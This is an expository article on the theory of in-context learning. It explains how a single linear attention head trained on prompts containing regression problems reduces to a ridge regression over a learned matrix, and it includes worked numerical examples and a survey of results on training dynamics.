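# Linear attention as ridge regression in context: how pretraining a single attention head learns to predict from prompts

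## The prediction task, linear attention and ridge regression

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given two example translations and a new word, as in "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model will usually continue with "dog".

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Linear attention is a simplified form of this operation. Training a single linear attention head on prompts that each contain a small regression problem can be written as a ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose solution is a single formula. Researchers can therefore calculate how much data in-context learning needs, at least in this small case.

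### A regression problem inside a prompt

The translation example comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, who also recognized that its result is ambiguous. A language model's training data contains a lot of French vocabulary, so a correct "dog" could mean that the model learned a new task from two examples, or only that the examples indicated a task it had already learned. They replaced the words with numbers to distinguish these possibilities.

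In their version a prompt is a sequence x₁, y₁, ..., xℓ, yℓ of inputs and labels, followed by a query input whose label the model must predict. Each input is a vector of d numbers. A hidden task vector w links inputs to labels:

y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. Take d = 2, no noise, and w = (2, −1). The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then have the labels 2, −1 and 1, and for the query input (3, 2) the right answer is 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. The task vector stays the same throughout a prompt and changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to get w, or something that does the same work, from the examples.

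Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on such prompts, with 20-dimensional inputs. Its error on new task vectors was close to that of least squares, the best method available when the labels have no noise. They also studied decision trees and small neural networks, but theorists took up the linear case.

In the regression version of in-context learning, the experimenter sets every quantity, and classical statistics supplies the best achievable error for comparison. With language models, nobody can count the tasks in a web-sized body of text or be sure that a test task is missing from it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) add in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of that field, that experiments on language models often reach contradictory conclusions because the results depend on settings and hyperparameters. The regression version also makes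 it easier to see what needs explaining about in-context learning. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) remark in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, seen from outside, an in-context learner takes in data and produces predictions like any other learning algorithm, such as ordinary least squares. What needs explaining is how training produces the algorithm itself.

The exact theory mostly follows the set-up of Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. They draw each entry of an input from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d, and each entry of a task vector from a Gaussian with variance 1. The noiseless label w·x then has a variance of about 1 whatever the dimension d, so the noise variance ρ is also the noise-to-signal ratio. They draw k task vectors once, before pretraining. Each of the n pretraining prompts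 then gets one of the k at random, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. If n is larger than k, some prompts must share a task vector, as Letey (2025) points out in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the linear experiment of Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| d | numbers in each input (and in w) | 20 |
| ℓ | labelled examples in a prompt | up to 40 |
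| n | pretraining prompts | 32 million |
| k | distinct task vectors in pretraining | 32 million, a new one for each prompt |
| ρ | variance of the label noise | 0 |

### Attention with and without the softmax

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most models still use. At each position in the sequence, learned matrices turn the vector there into a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position, which gives a score for each. It divides the scores by the square root of the key dimension to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those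 weights. One such unit is called a head. A full transformer runs several heads side by side and stacks many layers of them, with small feed-forward networks in between.

The two-dimensional prompt from above shows how this affects a regression problem. We choose the weights by hand so that each example's key is its input, its value is its label, and the query vector is the query input (3, 2). The scores of the three examples are then 3, 2 and 5. If we leave out the scaling and let the query attend only to the examples, softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, and the weighted average of the labels 2, −1 and 1 is about 1.03. The right answer is 4, which no set of softmax weights could produce because a weighted average of the labels cannot exceed the largest label, 2.

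Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. Here the sum is 3·2 + 2·(−1) + 5·1 = 9, and dividing by the number of examples gives 3. That is still wrong, but better weights can correct it. The output also has the right form, because it doubles when the query input doubles, as w·x does, which would not happen under softmax.

Linear attention is named for how its computation grows with sequence length. With softmax, a model must compute a score for every pair of positions, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) observed in *Transformers are RNNs* that, without the exponential, the multiplications can be reordered. The model can add up the products of keys and values once and reuse that sum for every query, so the computation grows linearly with the length. Their version still passes keys and queries through a function that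 keeps scores positive and divides by the total score, but the theoretical papers drop both steps.

Some working language models use linear attention, usually alongside softmax attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes two such models, one with four linear layers for each softmax layer and the other with seven. Their designers chose this mixture partly because linear attention alone is weaker at retrieving items from the context. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers in these hybrids build the query that the softmax layers then use. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) give this growing use as one reason to study the linear head, in addition to the older reason that its mathematics is tractable. The practical versions have gates and more elaborate memory updates, so the head studied in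 the theory is much simpler.

### The prompt as a matrix

An attention head takes in a matrix with one column for each position. Lu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues before them, put each input and its label into the same column, with the label at the bottom. The query input goes last, with a zero where its label should be:

```
Z  =   x₁   x₂   ...   xℓ   xℓ₊₁
       y₁   y₂   ...   yℓ   0
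```

This embedding matrix has d + 1 rows and ℓ + 1 columns. For the small example it is

```
Z  =   1    0    1    3
       0    1    1    2
       2   −1    1    0
```

and a perfect predictor would put a 4 in the bottom-right corner. The linear attention head computes

A = Z + (1/ℓ) · VZ · (KZ)ᵀ(QZ)

where V, K and Q are learned weight matrices. The columns of VZ are the values, those of KZ the keys and those of QZ the queries, and (KZ)ᵀ(QZ) is the table of all scores. The output A has the same shape as Z, and its bottom-right entry is the prediction ŷ. Everything else in A goes unused.

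The head adds its input Z back to its output, but the query's placeholder label is 0, so the prediction comes entirely from the attention term. The query column also has a key, and in the hand-weighted example it scores 13 against itself, more than any labelled example does. Its value is its label, 0, so it contributes nothing to the attention term. Under softmax, a score of 13 would have given the query column far more weight than the labelled examples.

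Garg and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate positions, so the network has to work out which label belongs to which input. Putting each input in the same column as its label removes that step, and a single head could hardly manage the task otherwise. The paired layout has become common in this line of theory. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) uses the same matrix with the same masked label, and trains by ridge regression, minimising squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

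### Least squares, ridge regression and the ridgeless limit

Suppose each label is an unknown number w times its input, plus noise. If the true w is 2 and the noise adds 1 to each label, inputs 1 and 2 have labels 3 and 5. Least squares estimates w by minimising the sum of squared errors, (3 − w)² + (5 − 2w)². The solution is the sum of the products of inputs and labels, 13, divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 5, which gives 2.6.

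Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² to the sum of squares, where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The solution becomes 13/(5 + λ), which is about 2.17 when λ = 1 and 1.3 when λ = 5. The ridge estimate is the least-squares estimate times 5/(5 + λ), so a larger λ pulls it closer to zero.

In this case a little shrinkage helped, because the noise had pushed the estimate up. If the noise had instead subtracted 1 from each label, least squares would have given 1.4 and ridge with λ = 1 about 1.17, which is further from the truth. As Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*, ridge regression biases estimates towards zero but makes them vary less with the noise. How much to shrink depends on how noisy the data are. When the unknowns are themselves Gaussian with mean zero, the best λ is exactly the noise variance divided by the variance of the unknowns. Analysts rarely know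 either variance, so they usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data with several values of λ and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) set out this procedure step by step in *Mathematics of Data Science*.

With many unknowns the same calculation runs on matrices. If the rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of labels, the ridge solution is

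(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Least squares is the same formula without λI, and it breaks down when XᵀX has no inverse, which always happens when there are more unknowns than observations. Adding λ along the diagonal cures this.

The ridge penalty also determines which solution is chosen when many fit perfectly. Take a single observation, input (1, 2) with label 5, and two unknown coefficients. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all reproduce the label, as do infinitely many others. Ridge regression returns (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). As λ shrinks towards zero, called the ridgeless limit, this approaches (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the perfect fits, 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). In this limit, ridge regression gives the least squares solution when observations are plentiful and the smallest perfect fit when they are scarce.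 Lu and colleagues state their main formulas in the ridgeless limit because they are simpler there, but some of the formulas' stranger behaviour comes from the absence of any real penalty.

### Two ridge regressions

Ridge regression can enter this subject in two places, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The pretraining ridge regression fits the weights of the head. Each data point is a whole prompt together with the true label of its query. The unknowns are the entries of a single matrix, Γ, which combines the head's useful weights. In Lu and colleagues' version, Γ has d(d + 1) entries, or 420 when d = 20, and the fit uses all n pretraining prompts. The fit happens once, and the weights stay fixed afterwards.

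The in-prompt ridge estimator solves a far smaller problem. It estimates the d entries of a prompt's task vector from the ℓ examples in that prompt, separately for each prompt. In the set-up above, the entries of w have variance 1, so the best penalty is ρ. With that penalty, no other predictor has a lower average error on new Gaussian tasks.

"Linear attention as ridge regression" refers to the ridge regression done in pretraining. The trained head does not necessarily perform ridge regression on the prompt. A bank may fit a credit-scoring formula by ridge regression, but the formula itself only computes a weighted sum, and the trained head likewise only multiplies and adds. On the small prompt's three examples, least squares recovers w = (2, −1) and predicts 4, whereas the hand-weighted head predicted 3. How much of that gap pretraining can close, and whether the result should be called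 regression on the prompt, depends on the learned Γ.

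## How the layer's output reduces to an inner product with one matrix

The linear attention layer has three weight matrices, V, K and Q, and no Γ. For inputs of 20 numbers, V, K and Q hold 1,323 weights in total, while Γ holds 420. Most of the missing weights can be removed with algebra because they either have no effect on the prediction or affect it only through a product with other weights. Theorists choose to set the remaining 20 to zero, which requires justification.

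A prompt with four examples is enough to check each step by hand. Take the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the task vector w = (2, −1) and no noise. The labels are then 2, −1, 1 and 3. For the query input (3, 1) the right answer is 5. The embedding matrix is

```
Z  =   1    0    1    1    3
       0    1    1   −1    1
       2   −1    1    3    0
```

### Reading off the bottom-right entry

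Transposing a product reverses its order, so (KZ)ᵀ = ZᵀKᵀ, and the layer can be rewritten as

A = Z + (1/ℓ) · V (ZZᵀ) (KᵀQ) Z

K and Q now appear only in the product KᵀQ, called M. Lu and colleagues assume that the keys and queries have at least d + 1 entries, which allows M to be any matrix of its size. Shorter keys and queries would limit the rank of M.

The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of A, where the added Z contributes only its placeholder 0. But *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) points out that adding Z does affect the prediction once a feed-forward layer follows the attention.

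The bottom-right entry of a matrix product depends only on the last row of the first factor and the last column of the last one. Here these are the last row of V and the last column of Z, which holds the query input, q for short, with a 0 below it. That 0 multiplies the last column of M, so the last column of M drops out too. To keep track of what remains, split both matrices into blocks:

```
V  =   V₁₁    v₁₂          M  =   M₁₁    m₁₂
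       v₂₁ᵀ   v₂₂                 m₂₁ᵀ   m₂₂
```

V₁₁ and M₁₁ are d × d matrices, v₂₂ and m₂₂ are single numbers, and the other blocks are vectors of length d. Only v₂₁, v₂₂, M₁₁ and m₂₁ can influence the prediction, and together they contain 441 weights when d = 20. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also observed this and set all the unused blocks to zero.

Between the two sets of weights stands ZZᵀ, which contains everything the head extracts from the prompt before it applies M to the query. Divided by ℓ, it has the blocks

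```
(1/ℓ) ZZᵀ  =   C    b
               bᵀ   s

b  =  (1/ℓ) · sum of yᵢxᵢ
s  =  (1/ℓ) · sum of yᵢ²
C  =  (1/ℓ) · (sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ  +  qqᵀ)
```

where the sums run over the ℓ labelled examples. The query input enters C but not b or s, because its label in Z is 0. In the four-example prompt, the products of label and input are (2, 0), (0, −1), (1, 1) and (3, −3), so b = (1.5, −0.75). The average squared label, s, is 15/4 = 3.75.

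It remains to multiply the row (v₂₁ᵀ, v₂₂) by these blocks and then by the column M produces from the query, which has M₁₁q on top and the number m₂₁·q below. Four terms come out:

ŷ = v₂₂ bᵀM₁₁q + v₂₂ s (m₂₁·q) + v₂₁ᵀCM₁₁q + (v₂₁·b)(m₂₁·q)

Up to notation, this is the formula that Lu and colleagues start from. It is exact, and nobody has yet set anything to zero.

| Term | Name | What it uses from the labelled examples |
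|---|---|---|
| v₂₂ bᵀM₁₁q | label–input term | the average product of label and input |
| v₂₂ s (m₂₁·q) | squared-label term | the average squared label |
| v₂₁ᵀCM₁₁q | label-free term | the inputs only |
| (v₂₁·b)(m₂₁·q) | one-direction term | the component of b along v₂₁ |

### What each term can contribute

The label–input term can solve the regression problem. Since yᵢ is w·xᵢ plus noise, b is on average E[xxᵀ]w, where E[xxᵀ] is the mean of xxᵀ over the input distribution. So b is a distorted, noisy copy of the task vector w. If v₂₂M₁₁ᵀ is close to the inverse of E[xxᵀ], it roughly undoes the distortion, and the term is close to w·q. Lu and colleagues take this as a hint of how the trained head might work.

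The one-direction term also contains b, but it keeps only the component along the single direction v₂₁ and looks at the query only along m₂₁. In 100 dimensions that is very little. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, give this as their reason for dropping it. There is a stronger reason. The one-direction and label–input terms add up to

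qᵀ (v₂₂M₁₁ᵀ + m₂₁v₂₁ᵀ) b

and the bracket is just some d × d matrix. A head without the one-direction term can have the same matrix there by using a different M₁₁. Nothing the term computes is lost when it goes.

The label-free term differs in that no other term can reproduce it exactly. But it carries no information about a new task vector w, because the inputs are drawn independently of w. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) considers a prompt with no examples. The query input carries no information about the task, so the best prediction under squared error is the one for the average task vector, which is zero. Adding unlabeled inputs would not change this prediction.

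The remaining term, the squared-label term, uses the labels but not their signs. Suppose we reverse the signs of a prompt's task vector and noise. All the labels change sign, and so does the correct answer. The average product b also changes sign, but s and C don't change. So the label–input term changes sign with the correct answer, as it should, while the squared-label and label-free terms stay the same.

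The four-example prompt shows how the squared-label term can increase the error. Let v₂₂ = 1 and v₂₁ = 0, and let M₁₁ be the identity matrix. The label–input term is then b·q = 3.75, which is 1.25 too low. With m₂₁ = (0.1, 0), the squared-label term adds 3.75 × 0.3 = 1.125, which brings the prediction to 4.875, much closer to the correct answer of 5. For the reversed task vector (−2, 1), however, the correct answer is −5, and the same addition moves the prediction from −3.75 to −2.625. Averaged over the two prompts, the squared error rises by exactly 1.125², from about 1.56 to 2.83. Whenever a task vector and its negative are equally likely, a contribution that ignores the sign of the labels adds its mean square to the mean squared error, so a head does best without it.

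Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, use this symmetry to prove a theorem about heads in which every block is free. They assume standard Gaussian inputs, a fresh Gaussian task vector for each prompt and an average over unlimited prompts. Then every head with the lowest possible error predicts a constant times b·q, so the other features vanish without being removed by hand. The result also holds when the labels come from nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks, provided that a function and its negative are equally likely and that rotating the inputs doesn't change the distribution of functions. Their layer leaves out the query's attention to itself, which only removes qqᵀ from C and doesn't affect the argument.

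### Setting v₂₁ to zero

Lu and colleagues set v₂₁ = 0 before pretraining, which removes the label-free and one-direction terms. They expect the best v₂₁ to be approximately zero by symmetry. Their inputs and task vectors are isotropic, meaning that no direction in space is special, whereas a nonzero v₂₁ would favor one direction.

That reasoning does not apply to some later uses of the model, because their tasks have special directions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues allow task vectors to vary more in some directions than in others, and Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, confine them to a low-dimensional subspace. The argument from reversed signs still applies in both cases, because it requires only that w and −w are equally likely, which is true of their mean-zero Gaussian task vectors.

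Zhang, Frei and Bartlett justify the step through training. They start the head with v₂₁ and m₂₁ at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the error averaged over infinitely many prompts. Both blocks then stay at zero. The gradient for v₂₁ is the average of the prediction error times the effect of a small change in v₂₁ on the prediction. While both blocks are zero, reversing the sign of w reverses the sign of the error but does not change the effect of v₂₁, which comes only through the label-free term. Their product therefore averages to zero. The same holds for m₂₁, whose effect comes through the squared labels.

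In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) also start these blocks at zero in layers with several heads, because the model can reach the lowest error without them. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) also relies on the blocks staying at zero to make its analysis of training tractable. But blocks that stay at zero when they start there may not converge to zero from other starting points. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe setting the blocks to zero as stable under stochastic gradient descent, the noisy, finite-step method used in practice, whereas Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved this for gradient flow and left finite steps and other starting points to future work.

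The algebra does not imply v₂₁ = 0, so setting it to zero restricts the head. With unlimited fresh tasks, this restriction does not increase the minimum loss. With k tasks drawn once and n prompts, the symmetry between task vectors and their negatives holds only approximately, and an unrestricted head would generally use the extra weights to fit its particular sample a little better. At k = 1 the symmetry fails completely, because pretraining includes only one task vector and not its negative. In a long prompt, C is close to a fixed matrix, so the label-free term is close to the same linear function of the query for every prompt. A head could store the one task vector in that term and ignore the labels. With more tasks, it could store their average. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* studies tasks that share a common signal, for which a fixed function of the query is also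 useful on new tasks.

Lu and colleagues rule out this route but allow a very similar one, because they keep m₂₁. In their set-up, the average squared label s is close to 1 + ρ in large prompts with many dimensions, whatever the prompt's task vector. The squared-label term is then close to a fixed linear function of the query too, so a head can store the average pretraining task in m₂₁. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drop both m₂₁ and v₂₁, which removes the squared-label term and leaves only the label–input term. Lu and colleagues note that their predictor differs from the earlier one only by the added squared-label term.

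| Work | v₂₁ | m₂₁ | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | set to zero | kept | d(d + 1) |
| Bai and Huang | never arises | kept | d(d + 1) |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | starts and stays at zero | starts and stays at zero | d² |
| Takanami and colleagues | dropped | dropped | d² |

Bai and Huang avoid the problem by fixing the value matrix V at the identity. Its last row is then zeros followed by a 1, so v₂₁ is zero and v₂₂ is 1. They keep the squared-label weights in their general solution but set them to zero for a further analysis, partly because they had seen these weights vanish in earlier work.

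### The matrices Γ and H

With v₂₁ = 0 the prediction has two terms left:

ŷ = v₂₂ bᵀM₁₁q + v₂₂ s (m₂₁·q)

Lu and colleagues collect the weights in one matrix and the prompt's data in another, each with d rows and d + 1 columns:

```
Γ  =  v₂₂ · [ M₁₁ᵀ/d    m₂₁ ]

H  =  q · [ d·bᵀ    s ]
```

Γ is the learned matrix and H the prompt matrix. H is a column times a row, so each of its entries is one entry of the query input times one of the d + 1 numbers in the bracket. The inner product ⟨Γ, H⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds everything up. In the first d columns the factors d and 1/d cancel, and the sum is v₂₂ qᵀM₁₁ᵀb, which is the label–input term written backwards. The last column gives v₂₂ s (m₂₁·q), the squared-label term. Therefore

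ŷ = ⟨Γ, H⟩

The factor d keeps the columns of H similar in size. Input entries have variance 1/d in this set-up, so the entries of b shrink roughly like 1/d when the prompt length grows in proportion to d, while s stays near 1 + ρ. Moving a factor of d from the weights to the data changes no prediction, but it matters once a ridge penalty treats all entries of Γ alike. Without the factor, the label–input weights would have to be about d times larger to give the same predictions, so the penalty would fall far more heavily on them.

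Every Γ corresponds to some restricted head, because we can set v₂₂ = 1 and read M₁₁ and m₂₁ off Γ. Many other heads give the same Γ, since doubling v₂₂ and halving M leaves it unchanged, as does any change to K and Q that preserves their product. Searching over Γ is therefore the same as searching over all restricted heads, without the duplicates.

For the four-example prompt, leave out the factor d and set m₂₁ = 0. The prompt matrix is then simply the query input times bᵀ:

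```
H  =   4.5   −2.25
       1.5   −0.75
```

If Γ is the identity matrix, the inner product adds the two diagonal entries, 4.5 and −0.75, and the prediction is 3.75. If Γ is 4/3 times the identity, the prediction is 5, which is correct.

The factor is 4/3 because the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the four examples is 0.75 times the identity. This means b = 0.75w for any task vector w, so multiplying by 4/3 recovers w exactly. With these four inputs and no noise, this Γ would give the correct prediction for every query in every task.

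It fails on other inputs. The three-example prompt from the previous section had the same task vector but lacked the input (1, −1), and there b = (1, 0). Multiplying by 4/3 gives an estimate of (1.33, 0), but the true w is (2, −1). The prediction for that prompt's query, (3, 2), happens to be correct at 4, but for the query (0, 1) it would be 0 instead of −1. The matrix that recovers w from those three inputs has 2 in both diagonal entries and −1 in the other two. A head uses one Γ for all prompts, so when the inputs vary, the Γ learned in pretraining has to be a compromise.

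### Linear in the weights, cubic in the prompt

The prediction is linear in Γ, so doubling Γ doubles the prediction, and adding two Γ matrices adds their predictions. But the prediction is cubic in the prompt, because each entry of H is built from products of three numbers in Z: an entry of the query input, a label, and either an entry of an example input or the same label again. If we double every number in the four-example prompt, the prediction with Γ at 4/3 times the identity goes from 5 to 40, while the right answer only goes to 10. Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore call H's entries cubic features, and they stress that linear attention is nonlinear despite its name.

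The prediction is also not linear in the weights normally adjusted in training. It multiplies v₂₂ by M₁₁, and M is itself a product of K and Q. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett write the prediction as a quadratic function of the entries of V and M and show that this function is not convex, so gradient descent is not automatically guaranteed to find the best weights. They prove separately that gradient flow finds them from their starting point. The squared error is, however, a convex quadratic function of Γ.

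Adding heads does not enlarge the set of possible predictions, as long as each head's M is unrestricted. The heads' outputs add up, so their Γ matrices add up to a single matrix of the same size. Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe a multi-head layer as a two-layer linear network that takes the cubic features as input, with the key–query weights as the first layer and the value weights as the second. They trained an eight-head attention layer and the equivalent network on the same data from the same initial weights, and the two error curves matched closely. Each prompt had 31 examples, and each input had four numbers.

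The number of heads matters more when keys and queries are short, as they usually are in working transformers. If they have length one, each head can contribute only a rank-one matrix to the first d columns of Γ. The matrix in the small example, 4/3 times the identity, would then need two heads, and producing every possible matrix in d dimensions would take at least d heads. The exact theory of a single head assumes there is no such limit, so pretraining can set all d(d + 1) entries of Γ freely.

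## Pretraining as a ridge regression over prompts

The prediction ⟨Γ, H⟩ is linear in Γ, so pretraining can be written as an ordinary ridge regression with the entries of H as its features. Lu and colleagues choose the Γ that minimises

sum over μ of (y_μ − ⟨Γ, H_μ⟩)²  +  (n/d) · λ · ‖Γ‖²

Here μ runs over the n pretraining prompts, H_μ is the matrix of prompt μ, and y_μ is the label of its query. ‖Γ‖ is the Frobenius norm of Γ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

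Γ is a matrix, whereas the ridge formula needs a vector of unknowns. Stacking the rows of Γ into one long vector g, and those of H_μ into h_μ, solves this without changing any prediction, because ⟨Γ, H_μ⟩ is the same number as g·h_μ. At the minimum the derivative with respect to g is zero, which means

(sum of h_μh_μᵀ + (n/d)λI) g  =  sum of y_μh_μ

and therefore

g  =  (sum of h_μh_μᵀ + (n/d)λI)⁻¹ · (sum of y_μh_μ)

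This is the usual ridge solution (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with a flattened prompt in each row of X and (n/d)λ as the penalty.

A case with four prompts can be solved by hand. Every prompt has the four example inputs from the previous section, for which b = 0.75w. The prompts pair each of the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with each of the query inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), without noise. The correct answer is 1 when the query equals the task vector and 0 otherwise. If we again leave out the factor d and the squared-label column, each H has a single nonzero entry, 0.75, in a different place for each prompt, so the objective splits into four separate problems, one per entry of Γ. The optimal off-diagonal entries are 0, and both diagonal entries are 0.75/(0.5625 + 2λ), since n/d = 2. As λ goes to zero, the diagonal entries approach 4/3, the value found earlier for these inputs. With λ = 0.1, they are about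 0.98.

If we remove the prompt whose task vector and query are both (0, 1), no remaining prompt involves the second diagonal entry, so the penalty sets it to 0. For the task vector (2, −1) and the query (3, 1), the ridgeless prediction becomes 6 instead of 5.

### The penalty and the number of unknowns

The factor n/d scales the penalty in proportion to the number of prompts, n. Dividing the whole objective by n turns the error term into an average squared error and the penalty into (λ/d)‖Γ‖². Without the n, the penalty would matter less as the number of prompts grew. Training software usually does the same by averaging the error over prompts and keeping the penalty strength fixed.

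The factor 1/d in the penalty λ/d matches the size of the features. Each entry of H is the product of an entry of the query input, which has variance 1/d, and an entry of d·b, which has variance of about 1 + (1 + ρ)/α. The second variance doesn't change with d as long as the prompt length grows in proportion to d, so the variances of the entries of H are proportional to 1/d, as is the penalty. In the simplest case, with an unlimited number of very long prompts, no noise and a new task vector for each prompt, the penalty multiplies Γ by 1/(1 + λ) in any dimension. Bai and Huang leave the factor d out of their features, whose variances are then proportional to 1/d³, so they suggest scaling λ by 1/d³ when d is large.

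Γ has d² + d unknowns, or 10,100 when d = 100, the dimension Lu and colleagues use in most of their simulations. The matrix to invert has about 102 million entries at that dimension, which an ordinary computer can handle. At d = 1,000 it would have about a trillion. If there are fewer prompts than unknowns, an equivalent formula inverts an n × n matrix instead, where n is the number of prompts.

The features are also far from independent. When d = 100, all 10,100 entries of h_μ are products of only 201 numbers, 100 from the query input and 101 from the labelled examples. The solution formula still holds, but textbook formulas for the error of ridge regression often assume independent features, so calculating Γ's error on new prompts takes more work.

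### A fixed dataset, fitted to convergence

For any λ above zero, the objective is strictly convex, so exactly one Γ minimises it, regardless of the starting weights, the learning rate or the order of the prompts. The explicit formula makes this Γ easy to compute and, more importantly for theorists, lets them express the error in terms of n, ℓ, k, ρ and λ without simulating any training.

For their analysis, Lu and colleagues have to assume that training uses a fixed set of n prompts and continues until the fit stops improving. They acknowledge that language models train differently, with nearly every update using fresh text. They expect that some of their findings, such as double descent (where error rises and then falls again as data are added), will not carry over to training on fresh data.

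Fresh data do not necessarily lead to a different Γ, though. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) use each prompt for only one step of stochastic gradient descent. They train the d × d matrix directly, without the squared-label column, and lower the step size as training proceeds. They prove that the error averaged over all possible prompts is convex in this matrix and has a unique minimiser. They also bound the excess error by two terms. The first is the error that gradient descent would still have with unlimited data, which shrinks exponentially. The second comes from having seen only finitely many tasks, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number. With enough fresh prompts, a single pass therefore approaches the same matrix as an unpenalised least-squares fit to a very large dataset, although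 the two procedures differ when prompts are scarce.

Bai and Huang solve the case of a fixed dataset. Because their value matrix is fixed, the loss is quadratic in the trained weights and gradient flow has an exact solution:

g(t)  =  g*  +  e^(−At) (g(0) − g*)

where g* is the ridge solution and A is the average of h_μh_μᵀ plus λI, with λ in their scaling. Along each eigenvector of A, the distance to the ridge solution decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Gradient flow on Γ thus always ends at the ridge solution if λ is positive, but the time it takes depends on the smallest eigenvalue. Without a penalty, and with n = d² prompts, Bai and Huang found a smallest eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁷. For ten-dimensional inputs the average is roughly 10⁻³, so the slowest direction needs about ten thousand times as long as a typical one. "Fitted to convergence" can be a demanding assumption.

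With fewer prompts than unknowns and no penalty, some eigenvalues are zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors. In the example with the missing prompt, a second diagonal entry that started at 7 would remain at 7. Starting from zero avoids this problem, because every gradient step adds a linear combination of the vectors h_μ, so the weights always remain such a combination. The only perfect fit of this form is the one with the smallest norm, so unpenalised gradient descent from zero leads to the ridgeless limit.

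Reaching the ridge solution is not always desirable. Bai and Huang trained on prompts with 100 examples of ten-dimensional inputs, starting from zero weights and with λ = 0.01. The test error fell steadily with 100 training prompts, but with only 10 it rose during training while the training error fell close to zero. The fully trained head in the 10-prompt case had a higher test error than a head that always answers 0.

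### Training values, keys and queries

Real training adjusts V, K and Q, and the loss is not convex in them. For example, suppose the prediction depends on the product of two weights, v and m, and the best value of that product is 1. The error is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0). A convex function cannot rise between two minima. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero.

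For one head with v₂₁ = 0 and no penalty, points like this are the only places where training could get stuck away from the minimum. If we again leave out the factor d, Γ = v₂₂M, where M is the useful part of the key–query product. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to Γ. The gradient with respect to M is then v₂₂G, which vanishes only if G = 0 or v₂₂ = 0. If G = 0, Γ already solves the convex problem. If v₂₂ = 0 and G is not zero, the head predicts 0 for every prompt, but some small change to v₂₂ and M together lowers the error, so the point is a saddle. This argument holds for any set of prompts, but it doesn't show that training will avoid the saddle or how long training will take.

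*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that one early analysis of linear attention identified the optimal weights without proving that training converges to them. It credits Zhang, Frei and Bartlett with proving convergence.

Their theorem concerns gradient flow on the error averaged over unlimited prompts. The labels have no noise, each prompt has a new Gaussian task vector, and the inputs are Gaussian with a covariance matrix Λ, the same in every prompt. Training starts from

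v₂₂ = σ,  M₁₁ = σΘΘᵀ,  and zeros in all other blocks

where σ is a positive number and Θ is a d × d matrix such that ΘΘᵀ has Frobenius norm 1 and ΘΛ is not zero. The size of σ has an upper limit. With

S = (1 + 1/ℓ)Λ + (tr Λ/ℓ)I

where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances, the condition is

σ² · (largest eigenvalue of S) · √d  <  2

Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a global minimum where v₂₂M₁₁ = S⁻¹. The unpenalised regression on Γ also converges to S⁻¹ as the number of prompts grows.

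The condition on σ means that training has to start from fairly small weights. For 20-dimensional inputs with unit variance and prompts of 40 examples, S is 1.525 times the identity and σ has to be below about 0.54, whereas v₂₂ ends at about 1.71. For inputs of this kind, the squared starting value must be less than 2/d times the squared final value.

The form of the starting point also matters. It gives v₂₂ and M₁₁ the same norm, and gradient flow keeps the norms equal because v₂₂² and ‖M₁₁‖² change at the same rate. It also makes M₁₁ positive semidefinite, so v₂₂M₁₁ points roughly towards the solution from the start. In the example with two weights, the starting point v = 0.1, m = −0.1 is balanced but has the wrong sign. Gradient flow from there keeps m equal to −v and ends at the saddle (0, 0). The slightest imbalance would let it escape, and training in practice is noisy, but a general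 theorem has to exclude such cases.

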